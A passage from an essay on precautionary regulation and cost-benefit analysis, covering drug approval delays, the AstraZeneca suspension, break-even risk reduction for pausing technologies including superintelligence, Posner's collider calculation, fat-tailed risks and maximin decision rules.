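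### Slow drugs and an interrupted vaccine

In 1962 the US Congress required drug companies to prove that a new drug worked, not just that it was safe. It also ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within a set time. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) used data from before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, and found that they had introduced less than half that number. He found little sign that the law had kept many useless drugs off the market, and compared its net effect on patients to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

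Peltzman's prediction assumes that the old pattern would have continued, but the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which they chose because it had not passed the same law. British research also became less productive, but the decline was much smaller, so they attributed some of the American decline to regulation and some to other causes. A count of new drugs also treats a fifth sedative as equal to the first effective treatment for a disease, and FDA officials replied that the number of important drugs had held fairly steady. Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced innovation, but the size of the loss is in doubt.

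Better evidence comes from the 1990s, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and set it review deadlines in return. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 life years. As an upper bound on the harm from faster reviews, it counted all the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, about 56,000 life years. So the older, slower reviews had lost more life years than they saved. However, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

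A much shorter halt began in March 2021, when Denmark suspended the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and others followed within days. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency declared that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of these countries resumed. *Interrupting Vaccination Policies Can Greatly Spread SARS-CoV-2* (Faranda et al., 2021) modelled the epidemic in France and Italy with and without the interruption. In the model, the interruption led to far more extra COVID-19 deaths than clots could have caused, even on pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine. The paper presents these estimates as rough, and they exclude any lasting loss of trust. In a YouGov poll that month, more than half of Germans called the vaccine unsafe.

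The clots turned out to be real. By 22 March, when about 25 million people in Europe had received the vaccine, the agency knew of 86 cases of the unusual clots, 18 of them fatal. The danger was greater for younger people, who were also less likely to become seriously ill with COVID-19. Cambridge University's Winton Centre compared the vaccine's benefits and harms for a period of low infection. Among 100,000 people in their sixties, the vaccine would prevent about 14 admissions to intensive care over 16 weeks and cause 0.2 cases of serious harm. Among 100,000 people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 cases of harm. Halting the vaccine for everyone was therefore a mistake for older people but reasonable for many younger ones, and several governments adopted roughly this division by age in April.

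### When caution was cheap or right

Congress passed the 1962 drug law because of thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957 and that many women took for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety. The German company withdrew the drug in November 1961, while the application was still pending. The FDA knows of 17 affected children in the United States, where some doctors had handed out trial samples. West Germany, with less than a third of the population, had thousands.

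The delay did Americans very little harm, because they already had other sedatives. Kelsey was lucky in one respect, because when she first held up the application, she was mainly worried about nerve damage in adults and had no evidence about birth defects. A demand for better data can therefore protect people from a harm that nobody has suspected yet, and cost estimates usually leave out this argument for precaution. Congress then passed a law about effectiveness, although Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the existing safety rules. Thalidomide is therefore good evidence for those older rules, but much weaker evidence for the stricter ones that Peltzman examined.

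In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to join them in halting certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they understood the hazards better. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that became stricter as the risk increased. The rules were relaxed over the following years as scientists gained experience, and American patients were using insulin from modified bacteria by the end of 1982. The feared epidemics never came, and in hindsight the danger looks small. The halt hindered researchers little because it covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months, though some of the later rules may have hindered them more.

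Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms*, examined how often regulators act against dangers that do not exist. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and judged only four to be genuine false alarms. One was the US response to swine flu in 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never arrived, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not settled whether it was.

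This usefully corrects critics who assume that most scares are baseless. But Hansen and Tickner asked whether there was a danger, not whether the benefits of the response exceeded its costs, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which precautions fail. Germany's closures would pass their test because reactors can melt down, but Jarvis would still count them as a costly mistake. Unsettled cases are also not evidence that the alarm was right.

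### Which cases get studied

The cases above show that precautions can cause many deaths and can also prevent many, but not how often either happens, because nobody has drawn a random sample of precautions. Economists tend to study a precaution when they suspect it did harm, and historians of asbestos or thalidomide choose cases in which a warning proved correct.

Successful precautions are also hard to recognise. If closing a reactor prevented a meltdown, or stopping an experiment prevented the release of a dangerous microbe, no one will ever know. Economists with good data can find the losses from cold homes and dirty air in mortality statistics. Published estimates may therefore undervalue precautions against rare disasters, because researchers can measure the losses but have to guess at the benefits.

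Most of these precautions were also regional. Americans found out what thalidomide did because Europeans took it, and they found out about drugs they were missing because the British already had them. Britain kept using the AstraZeneca vaccine while its neighbours stopped. Golden Rice is the exception, because no country grew it during the decade that Wesseler and Zilberman studied. This is largely why nobody can settle the argument about when it would have been ready. A worldwide halt would have the same problem, since neither its supporters nor its critics could point to a country that had gone ahead to show whether doing so brought harm or benefit.

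### Why the losses go unnoticed

Psychologists have found that people often judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from a failure to act, a tendency called omission bias. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 young children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu completely but kill some children. Anyone who only wants a child to survive should accept the vaccine as long as it kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. Some participants refused it even when it was much safer than the flu.

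Ritov and Baron also told some participants that only children in a certain risk group could die from the vaccine, and that no test could show who was in the group. The overall chance of death was the same, but more people refused the vaccine. They seem to have felt that they should not act while information was missing, even though they could not get it. A regulator who puts off a decision because something is unknown may be making the same mistake, unless waiting will provide the answer.

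Later researchers have found the bias less consistently in decisions than in moral judgements. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, argued that the wording of Ritov and Baron's questions had exaggerated people's reluctance to vaccinate, and found no general bias when they worded the questions differently. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios*, repeated a related experiment with 313 people, in which a tennis player either lets a rival eat food that will make him ill or recommends it to him. Participants again judged the recommendation more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect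 was stronger for blame than for choices.

Omission bias can help explain why officials hesitate to approve a drug, but not why Germany closed working nuclear plants, since closing them was an action. The visibility of the victims probably mattered more there. Deschenes points out that a nuclear accident is vivid, especially for Germans who remember Chernobyl, while a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular coal plant. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out.

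The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to this problem in 1968, when he contrasted a known girl who needs an expensive operation with the unknown people who will die if a hospital deteriorates. Economists call the unknown people statistical lives. Experiments suggest that the contrast affects people less than its fame implies. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) reviewed studies of giving and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between naming a victim and how much people gave. The difference may be larger in politics, because a named victim can sue, appear on television and testify to a legislature, while the family of someone who died before a drug arrived often does not know that the drug would have helped.

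### Who takes the blame and who takes the profit

Officials who approve a harmful drug can expect hearings and headlines, but they can usually expect neither for delaying a good one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about approvals were too frequent to count. If officials respond to that pressure, they will ask for more evidence than patients would want.

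Wesseler and Zilberman describe a similar pressure on governments, which may give weight to a technology's opponents because of elections, budgets or even bribes. In their model, waiting is more attractive the sooner a government expects to learn whether a fear is justified, which suggests that a new objection has the most effect shortly before a decision. With even odds that the fear is groundless, each dollar of feared cost counts for about $1.94 in other costs if the expected wait is one year, and about $1.63 if it is ten years. These results are the same whether the objection is honest or invented.

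Regulators also face pressure to approve drugs sooner. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon sped up its procedures. Patients with a deadly disease know that they are waiting and can organise. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how much risk of approving a useless drug regulators should accept for different diseases. The usual limit is 2.5 percent. The paper's limit for advanced pancreatic cancer is about 25 percent, because patients will die soon without treatment, but its limits for some less deadly conditions are stricter than the FDA's.

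Developers have the opposite incentive. A company that sells a product early collects the revenue, while other people bear much of the harm if the product is dangerous. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. In a trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older painkiller, and Merck suggested that the older drug had protected the patients who took it. Graham and colleagues (2005) later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, or about $35,000 to $55,000 per estimated case. Vioxx had brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003 alone.

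The mismatch grows with the size of the possible disaster, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth €1 billion can earn €20 million by launching a product early, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does €100 billion of damage. The expected damage is €100 million, so the launch is a bad idea. But even if the firm is fully liable, its own expected loss is only €1 million, so its owners gain by going ahead. Only insurance, a regulator or the scruples of the people in charge can make the firm take account of the other €99 million.

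Firms can also be too slow, since they do not collect all the benefits of their products either. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value their innovations create. A cheap crop for poor farmers may attract too little investment for this reason, and Golden Rice needed support from a humanitarian project. But when a product is profitable and the danger falls mostly on strangers, the developer's confidence that it is safe deserves no more weight than the regulator's confidence that delay is harmless, because in both cases other people bear the harm if the decision is wrong.

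### The reversal test

People may also favour a precaution just because it keeps things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a check for this status quo bias in *The Reversal Test*. The check is to ask someone who thinks changing a quantity in one direction would be bad whether changing it in the other direction would be good. Someone who rejects both changes is claiming that the present level is at or near the best possible. That would be a remarkable coincidence without some reason for it, which Bostrom and Ord think the person should be able to give.

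Suppose a regulator takes ten months to review a drug, and an official opposes cutting this to six because dangerous drugs might get through. By the same reasoning, perhaps the review should take fourteen months. If she opposes that too, because patients would die waiting, she has admitted that delay also does harm and must explain why ten months strikes the right balance. She may have a good answer, perhaps that the agency has tried other lengths or that reviewers find most faults by the ninth month. A developer who opposes any longer review should likewise have to explain why the current length isn't already too long.

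Jacob Nebel (2015) objects in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that preferring the status quo can be rational. People may have reason to keep a valuable thing because it already exists, even if they could replace it with something slightly better. A person might reasonably refuse to swap an old friend for a more amusing one, for example. If Nebel is right, someone can fail the reversal test and still be reasoning well. His defence is plausible for friendships, languages and ancient forests, but it is harder to apply to the length of a drug review, which few people value for its own sake. Officials deciding how long a review should take therefore still need evidence about how many people each extra month saves and how many it kills.

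## Setting the cost of delay against the risk

Comparing the people a precaution saves with the people it harms requires estimating how much harm the precaution causes, how much a catastrophe would destroy, and how much the precaution lowers the probability of that catastrophe.

### The break-even risk reduction

Let L be the loss from the catastrophe and C the cost of the precaution, in the same units. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe without the precaution and p₁ the probability with it. Going ahead without the precaution has an expected loss of p₀ × L, and taking it has an expected loss of p₁ × L + C. The precaution is therefore worth taking, in expected value, when

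(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

The term in brackets is the risk reduction. Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even risk reduction, C / L, which is the smallest fall in probability that makes the precaution worth its cost.

The test depends on how much a pause lowers the probability of disaster, so a large risk does not justify a pause that would leave it unchanged. If a technology has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster today and would have the same chance after a five-year pause, the pause has no safety benefit. A pause that lowers a risk from 3 percent to 1 percent does more good than one that lowers it from 30 percent to 29 percent. The original probability only limits how much a precaution can reduce the risk.

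Suppose a new medical technology would save 200,000 lives a year but might also cause a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people. A two-year pause would result in 400,000 deaths that the technology would have prevented. To break even, the pause would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 400,000 / 10,000,000, or 4 percentage points. A pause that lowered the risk from 10 percent to 8 percent would save 200,000 lives on average, half as many as would be lost to the delay. If the whole risk were only 3 percent, no two-year pause could be worthwhile, even one that made the technology perfectly safe.

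If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the break-even figure drops to 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000. The same reduction in risk, from 10 percent to 8 percent, would save 160 million lives on average. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the pause if one is thinking of a terrible accident and the other of extinction.

The formula overstates the number of lives lost by waiting, but only slightly unless the risk is large. If the technology was going to cause the catastrophe, releasing it two years earlier would not have saved the 400,000 people. With a 10 percent risk, the expected loss from the pause is closer to 360,000 lives, and the first threshold falls from 4 points to 3.6.

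### If the technology ended all deaths

Nobody knows how many lives an unfamiliar technology would save, but it can't prevent more deaths than would otherwise happen. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which argues that AI far more capable than humans could cure ageing and most disease, puts that number at about 170,000 a day. If such a technology prevented every death from its first day, each year of delay would lose about 62 million lives. To save as many lives as it loses, each year of delay would have to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by about 0.78 percentage points.

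A four-year pause would need to lower the risk of extinction by about 3.1 percentage points. That is much more than 0.005, but it is not enormous. Anyone who thinks a one-year pause would cut the risk by a full point should favour it on this count, even if the technology would be a perfect cure for death. A real technology would reach people gradually and not prevent every death, so the true threshold would be lower. It would be lower still for anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent.

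Counting lives gives every death the same weight, however long or well the people saved would live. Most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose the technology saved all 62 million but did nothing about ageing, so that they lived another 10 years on average, while the average person alive has 40 years left. A year of delay would then mean the loss of 620 million years of life, extinction would mean the loss of 320 billion, and the threshold would fall to about 0.19 points. If the technology also stopped ageing, an 80-year-old who died during the delay would lose as many years as a 20-year-old, and the threshold would return to about 0.78 points.

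Counting lives also stops making sense over long periods, because everyone now alive will eventually die if ageing continues. Bostrom therefore compares life expectancies. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if it kept their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

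(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent, and if those lives were also twice as good, it would be 67 percent.

These limits are much higher than most people would expect, but they come from a choice between launching now and never launching, so they aren't a reason to reject a pause. Someone who would accept a 90 percent risk rather than never launch should still wait a year if waiting would lower the risk to 80 percent, because the wait would double everyone's chance of the long life and add only a small chance of dying first.

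### Posner's sum for a particle collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which smashes gold nuclei together to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. Some people feared that it might produce a black hole, or a "strangelet", a lump of unfamiliar matter that could convert everything it touched into more of the same and consume the earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they concluded that well-established physical laws firmly ruled out these disasters, and saw no reason to delay the collider, which began operating in 2000.

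Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, thought somebody should have done the calculation, and he published his own in *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article by Eric Johnson, goes through it in detail. Posner valued a human life at $50,000, multiplied by 6 billion people, and doubled the result as a rough allowance for future generations, which made extinction a loss of $600 trillion. He assumed the collider had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it each year, which gave an expected loss of $60 million a year, or $600 million over ten years. He put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year, an arbitrary figure. After subtracting the costs of building and running the machine, he found that it would leave the world about $100 million worse off.

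Without the risk, the same figures would show a gain of about $500 million. Stopping the collider would have removed the whole risk but given up that gain, so the break-even risk was $500 million / $600 trillion, or about 1 in 1.2 million over the decade. Posner assumed a slightly higher risk of 1 in 1 million, so his verdict depended on a small difference between two very uncertain numbers.

Johnson repeated the calculation with inputs he considered equally reasonable: benefits of $3.0 billion, costs of $1.7 billion and a loss from extinction of $180 trillion. With the same yearly risk, the collider had a net benefit of $1.1 billion. On these figures, stopping it would have been worthwhile only if the risk was above about 1 in 140,000.

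Johnson also attacked Posner's value of $50,000 a life. Economists who study the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs usually put the value nearer $5 million. Posner reduced it because people ask for disproportionately little compensation for tiny risks, and might ask for none if the risk is small enough. Johnson replied that a death is equally bad whether it was likely or unlikely. He is right, at least for this kind of calculation, which already multiplies the loss by its probability. Lowering the value of a life because the probability is small counts that probability twice. At $5 million each, 6 billion lives are worth $30 quadrillion, and the break-even risk becomes about 1 in 60 million.

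Cost-benefit analysis could not show whether to run the collider, but it did show how much depends on the value assigned to a life, and that anyone who accepts the higher value needs a very strong assurance of safety. Johnson's conclusion that the analysis reveals little about the collider therefore seems too harsh.

Most physicists thought they had grounds to treat the risk as zero. Gary Feldman of Harvard told The Harvard Crimson that risk-benefit analysis "is only useful if the risk is non-zero". Posner had cited three other physicists who put the yearly chance of disaster at less than 1 in 5 million. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, points out that this limit mostly expresses doubt about whether the laws of nature allow dangerous strangelets at all. The collider might therefore never destroy the earth however long it ran, whereas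 somebody eventually wins a lottery with odds of 1 in 5 million.

For a single decision, this makes no difference to the expected value, since a doubt about a law of nature can be weighted like any other. It does matter when adding up the risk over several years. If the laws of nature rule out strangelets, the tenth year is as safe as the first, and each year without a disaster is some evidence that the laws do rule them out. Multiplying a first-year risk by ten therefore probably overstates the danger. But the collider's safe record does not prove Posner wrong, because a machine with a one in a million chance of disaster would almost certainly have had the same record.

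### When the estimate is wrong

An expert who calculates a tiny risk may have made a mistake. According to Johnson, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that such a calculation only gives the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

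Suppose an expert calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the expert's argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. Making the calculation more precise would hardly help, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

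Scientists do make such mistakes. Ord and his colleagues cite studies which found that journals had retracted more than 6 in every 100,000 papers in a life sciences database, and that about 11 percent of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman who was outside the area the US Navy had closed.

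The collider debate also contained errors. The physicists who set the limit of 1 in 5 million a year also said that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, noticed that their calculations showed only that a disaster very early in such a run was unlikely. Physicists also kept changing their reasons for dismissing black holes. In 1999 they argued that no foreseeable accelerator had enough energy to make one. Two years later, theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider, a bigger machine then under construction at CERN, could do so if space has extra dimensions. Physicists then argued that these black holes would evaporate. After a leading theorist questioned that, CERN turned in 2008 to an argument based partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars.

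Johnson finds this history unsettling. It could also be reassuring, because the conclusion still held after two of the arguments for it failed. Which reading is better depends on whether the physicists would have reported a danger if they had found one. Posner doubted that the review committee was disinterested, and cited the physicist Francesco Calogero's proposal for a "red team" that would try to prove the experiments dangerous. Kapusta replies that physicists enjoy attacking each other's work anyway, though he concedes that the case for two opposing teams makes sense to outsiders.

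The least well-supported number in the formula is the risk that remains if the argument fails, because nobody has statistics for it. It could be very low, since a flaw in a proof that a bridge will stand does not make the bridge fall. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk in the example would be only about 2 in a billion. We can therefore use the formula to show that a calculated risk of 1 in a billion is overconfident, but not to work out the correct figure.

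Allowing for error raises very low estimates of danger, but it also tends to lower confident estimates of what a precaution can do. Suppose analysts calculate that a pause would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, but there is an even chance that their model is wrong and the pause would achieve nothing. The expected risk reduction is then 2.5 points. The threshold in the example with 10 million deaths is 4 points, so the pause would meet it at 5 points but not at 2.5.

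### Losses without a limit

So far L has been a single number, but a catastrophe can be almost any size. The expected loss is then the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability, and that sum may be infinite. Suppose the chance of losing 10 units is 1 in 10, the chance of losing 100 is 1 in 100, the chance of losing 1,000 is 1 in 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as we include larger disasters. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, the total would never exceed about 1.11.

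A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are more likely than under a bell curve. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, explains that fat tails are hard to rule out because records contain too few extreme events for anyone to measure how quickly the probabilities fall as outcomes get more extreme. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that even if the true distribution has a thin tail, someone estimating it from limited data should allow for being wrong about its spread, and that allowance fattens the tail of the estimate.

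Weitzman applied the idea to climate change in 2009, after reviewing 22 studies that together implied a small chance of 10 or even 20 degrees of warming. In his model, people's welfare loss grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Combined with a fat tail, this makes the expected loss unbounded, so society should be willing to give up almost anything to reduce the risk. Weitzman called the result a "dismal theorem".

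William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied, in Rendall's summary, that three unlikely things would have to happen together: the climate would have to be extremely sensitive to greenhouse gases, the damage from warming would have to be very high, and scientists and governments would have to remain complacent as the warning signs appeared. The last point is a good one for a disaster that develops over a century, but it is less reassuring about a sudden one, such as an engineered pandemic, which may leave no time to respond to warnings.

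Nordhaus also warned that accepting the theorem would leave us in "a sea of anxiety" about countless infinitely bad outcomes. Pascal's infinite prize raises the same problem, but Rendall believes Weitzman meant a loss so large that a small chance of it could dominate the decision, not an infinite loss.

With a finite limit the test works again, though the result may depend on the limit. In the example above, capping the loss at a billion units gives an expected loss of 9 units, and capping it at a trillion gives 12. That difference is modest for a thousandfold change in the cap, but a fatter tail would make it much larger. The theorem is therefore a good reason to examine the worst cases closely instead of planning for the most likely one, but it can't support a particular precaution without an estimate of how much that precaution would shrink the tail.

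### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a government facing many possible catastrophes should not necessarily take every precaution that passes the test.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date unless somebody averts them. Each would halve consumption, meaning everything people spend on goods and services. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both now and later. Welfare from an amount of consumption c is −1/c, so each further loss hurts more as people get poorer. Starting from a consumption of 1, the choices are:

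| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Considered alone, averting either catastrophe is worthwhile, since people would give up 40 percent of their consumption to do it and it costs 35 percent. Averting both is better than doing nothing, but averting exactly one is best. Paying for the first precaution leaves people poorer, and the second is then worth only 33 percent of what they have left, which is less than it costs.

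Taking the best project first and then deciding about the rest can also go wrong. In a working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes* (2014), Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes. Averting the first is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, while averting either of the others is worth three eighths and costs a fifth. If the government could avert only one, it should choose the first, but if it can avert any number, it should avert only the second and third.

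The working paper also applies the method to seven real dangers, using rough estimates that Martin and Pindyck call speculative. Worth and cost are percentages of consumption given up permanently. Risk aversion measures how much more a loss hurts when people are already poor, and the two-catastrophe example used a value of 2.

| | Cost | Worth, risk aversion 2 | Avert? | Worth, risk aversion 4 | Avert? |
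|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large epidemic | 2 | 15.9 | yes | 30.9 | yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4 | 4.8 | no | 18.0 | yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3 | 8.6 | yes | 14.1 | yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3 | 4.7 | yes | 7.9 | no |
| Floods | 2 | 6.1 | yes | 9.6 | yes |
| Storms | 2 | 5.1 | yes | 8.2 | no |
| Earthquakes | 1 | 1.1 | no | 2.0 | no |

The benefit of averting each danger in the table exceeds the cost, yet the best policy does not avert two of them at the lower level of risk aversion and three at the higher. Climate catastrophe and bioterrorism swap places between the two levels because the working paper treats climate catastrophe as rare but severe and bioterrorism as ten times as frequent but much milder, and greater risk aversion gives more weight to the severe event. Even if the estimates are doubtful, this shows that the order of priorities depends on a judgement about risk as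 well as on the facts.

The effect matters only when precautions, individually or together, are expensive compared with the whole economy. It gives no reason to skip a cheap safety measure because another already exists. But a government that paused many important technologies at once could not justify the pauses as a group by showing that each was justified on its own.

With extinction risks, removing one danger makes it more valuable to remove another. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 81 percent to 90, a gain of 9 percentage points. Removing the other then raises it to 100, a gain of 10. The second precaution saves slightly more lives on average because the people it saves are no longer exposed to the first danger, though it may still be harder to fund.

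### Reporting a threshold without a probability

Often nobody can defend a figure for the risk of a new technology, let alone for how much a pause would reduce it. An analyst can still calculate C / L and report what someone would have to believe for the pause to be worthwhile. Bostrom's limits on acceptable risk work this way, since they follow from assumptions about the length and quality of life and need no estimate of the danger itself. For pauses, a table might look like this, with the break-even risk reduction in percentage points:

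| Lives lost through the pause | Catastrophe kills 10 million | Kills 1 billion | Kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 (two years, worked example) | 4 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 62 million (one year, upper bound) | impossible | 6.2 | 0.78 |
| 124 million (two years, upper bound) | impossible | 12.4 | 1.6 |

"Impossible" means that the pause would lead to more deaths than the catastrophe would. The table also shows which disagreements affect whether to support a pause. If the technology would save 200,000 lives a year and the fear is extinction, people should support a pause whether they think it would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten points. If the fear is an accident that kills 10 million, only those who think it would reduce the risk by ten points should support it.

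Restating the threshold as a share of the risk shows what people who disagree about the danger would each have to believe to support a year's pause. The threshold is 0.78 percentage points, so someone who puts the risk at 10 percent only has to believe that the pause would remove about 8 percent of it. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent has to believe that the pause would remove more than three quarters of it. Someone who puts it at 0.5 percent should reject the pause on this count even if it would remove the risk entirely.

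The analyst should then give the lowest and highest risk reductions for which there is a serious argument. The range should go below zero if the pause might create a larger risk than the one it removes. If the threshold lies outside the range, the decision is clear without estimating a probability. If it lies inside, the analyst should report that the evidence does not settle the matter and give the figure on which the decision depends.

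Farber suggests a way to decide in that situation. An official identifies the best and worst cases that are plausible enough to consider, and chooses a weight α, between 0 and 1, for the worst. Suppose that one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion, and that nobody can say which is more likely to be right. A precaution that costs $4 billion and would prevent all the harm is worth taking if

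α × 10 + (1 − α) × 1 > 4

which holds when α is above one third. The official can publish that figure too, so that the public can see how much pessimism the decision requires. With only two models, α enters the sum exactly as a probability would, and critics may say that it is a probability under another name. Farber presents it as a measure of hope and fear, which elected officials can choose openly instead of leaving it buried in a technical estimate.

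His best case includes the benefits that a precaution would give up, so the rule does not always favour caution. He thinks it supports strong precautions against climate change and weaker ones against nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the molecular scale. The benefits count for less as α rises, and when α reaches 1 the rule becomes maximin, which ranks options only by their worst cases.

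## Rules that look only at the worst outcome

Farber's weight α lets officials decide how much the worst case should count. Under maximin, only the worst case counts. The rule requires no probabilities, so it appeals to people who think nobody can supply them.

### When nobody knows the odds

The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each argued in 1921 that for some questions, nobody can calculate a probability. One of Keynes's examples was the price of copper twenty years ahead. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applies the idea to cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't attach probabilities to them. He imagines an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. You win $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and lose $1,000 for drawing a green one. Nobody could infer the proportions from your decision to play.

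Milton Friedman and other economists reply that we can treat people as if they had a probability for everything, because their choices imply one. Sunstein answers that anyone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strange noises, yet the dogs may have no idea of the real odds. He also rejects the suggestion that we treat unknown possibilities as equally likely, calling it arbitrary. The probabilities do depend on how we list the possibilities. Catastrophe gets a probability of one half if the list is "safe" and "catastrophe", but two thirds if it is "safe", "catastrophic accident" and "catastrophic misuse".

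These are good reasons to distrust a precise expected value, but Sunstein thinks that complete ignorance of the odds is "pretty rare" and that officials can often at least give a range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it, because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. Maximin is a serious candidate only when the range is so wide that some estimates favor the regulation and others don't.

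### What maximin ignores

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the trouble with maximin in a table of two options, where higher numbers are better:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

A follower of maximin chooses A because its worst outcome is 6, while B's is 5. She gives up 8 units in scenario 1 to gain 1 unit in scenario 2. This raises expected value only if scenario 2 has a probability above eight ninths. She would still choose A if B's outcome in scenario 1 were 15 million instead of 15.

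Someone who defends a precaution by maximin therefore doesn't have to claim that it gives up nothing. However large the lost benefits are, they affect the choice only if losing them makes the precaution's own worst outcome worse. Otherwise, the effect is much the same as entering them as zero in the table.

Maximin can also count against a precaution. In Hansson's example of the dying lake, the worst outcome is −17 with the treatment and −12 without it. Someone following maximin would leave the lake untreated, even though the treatment might save it.

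A rival rule, minimax regret, leads to the opposite choice. The regret of an outcome is how far it falls short of the best result available in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Treating the lake has a maximum regret of 5, when the treatment proves useless. Doing nothing has a maximum regret of 7, when the treatment would have worked and the lake dies without it. Under this rule, we should therefore treat the lake. In the table above, the maximum regret is 8 for A and 1 for B, so we should choose B.

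The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a version of the precautionary principle because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the principle can't be identical to both rules, since they contradict each other.

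### Gardiner's conditions

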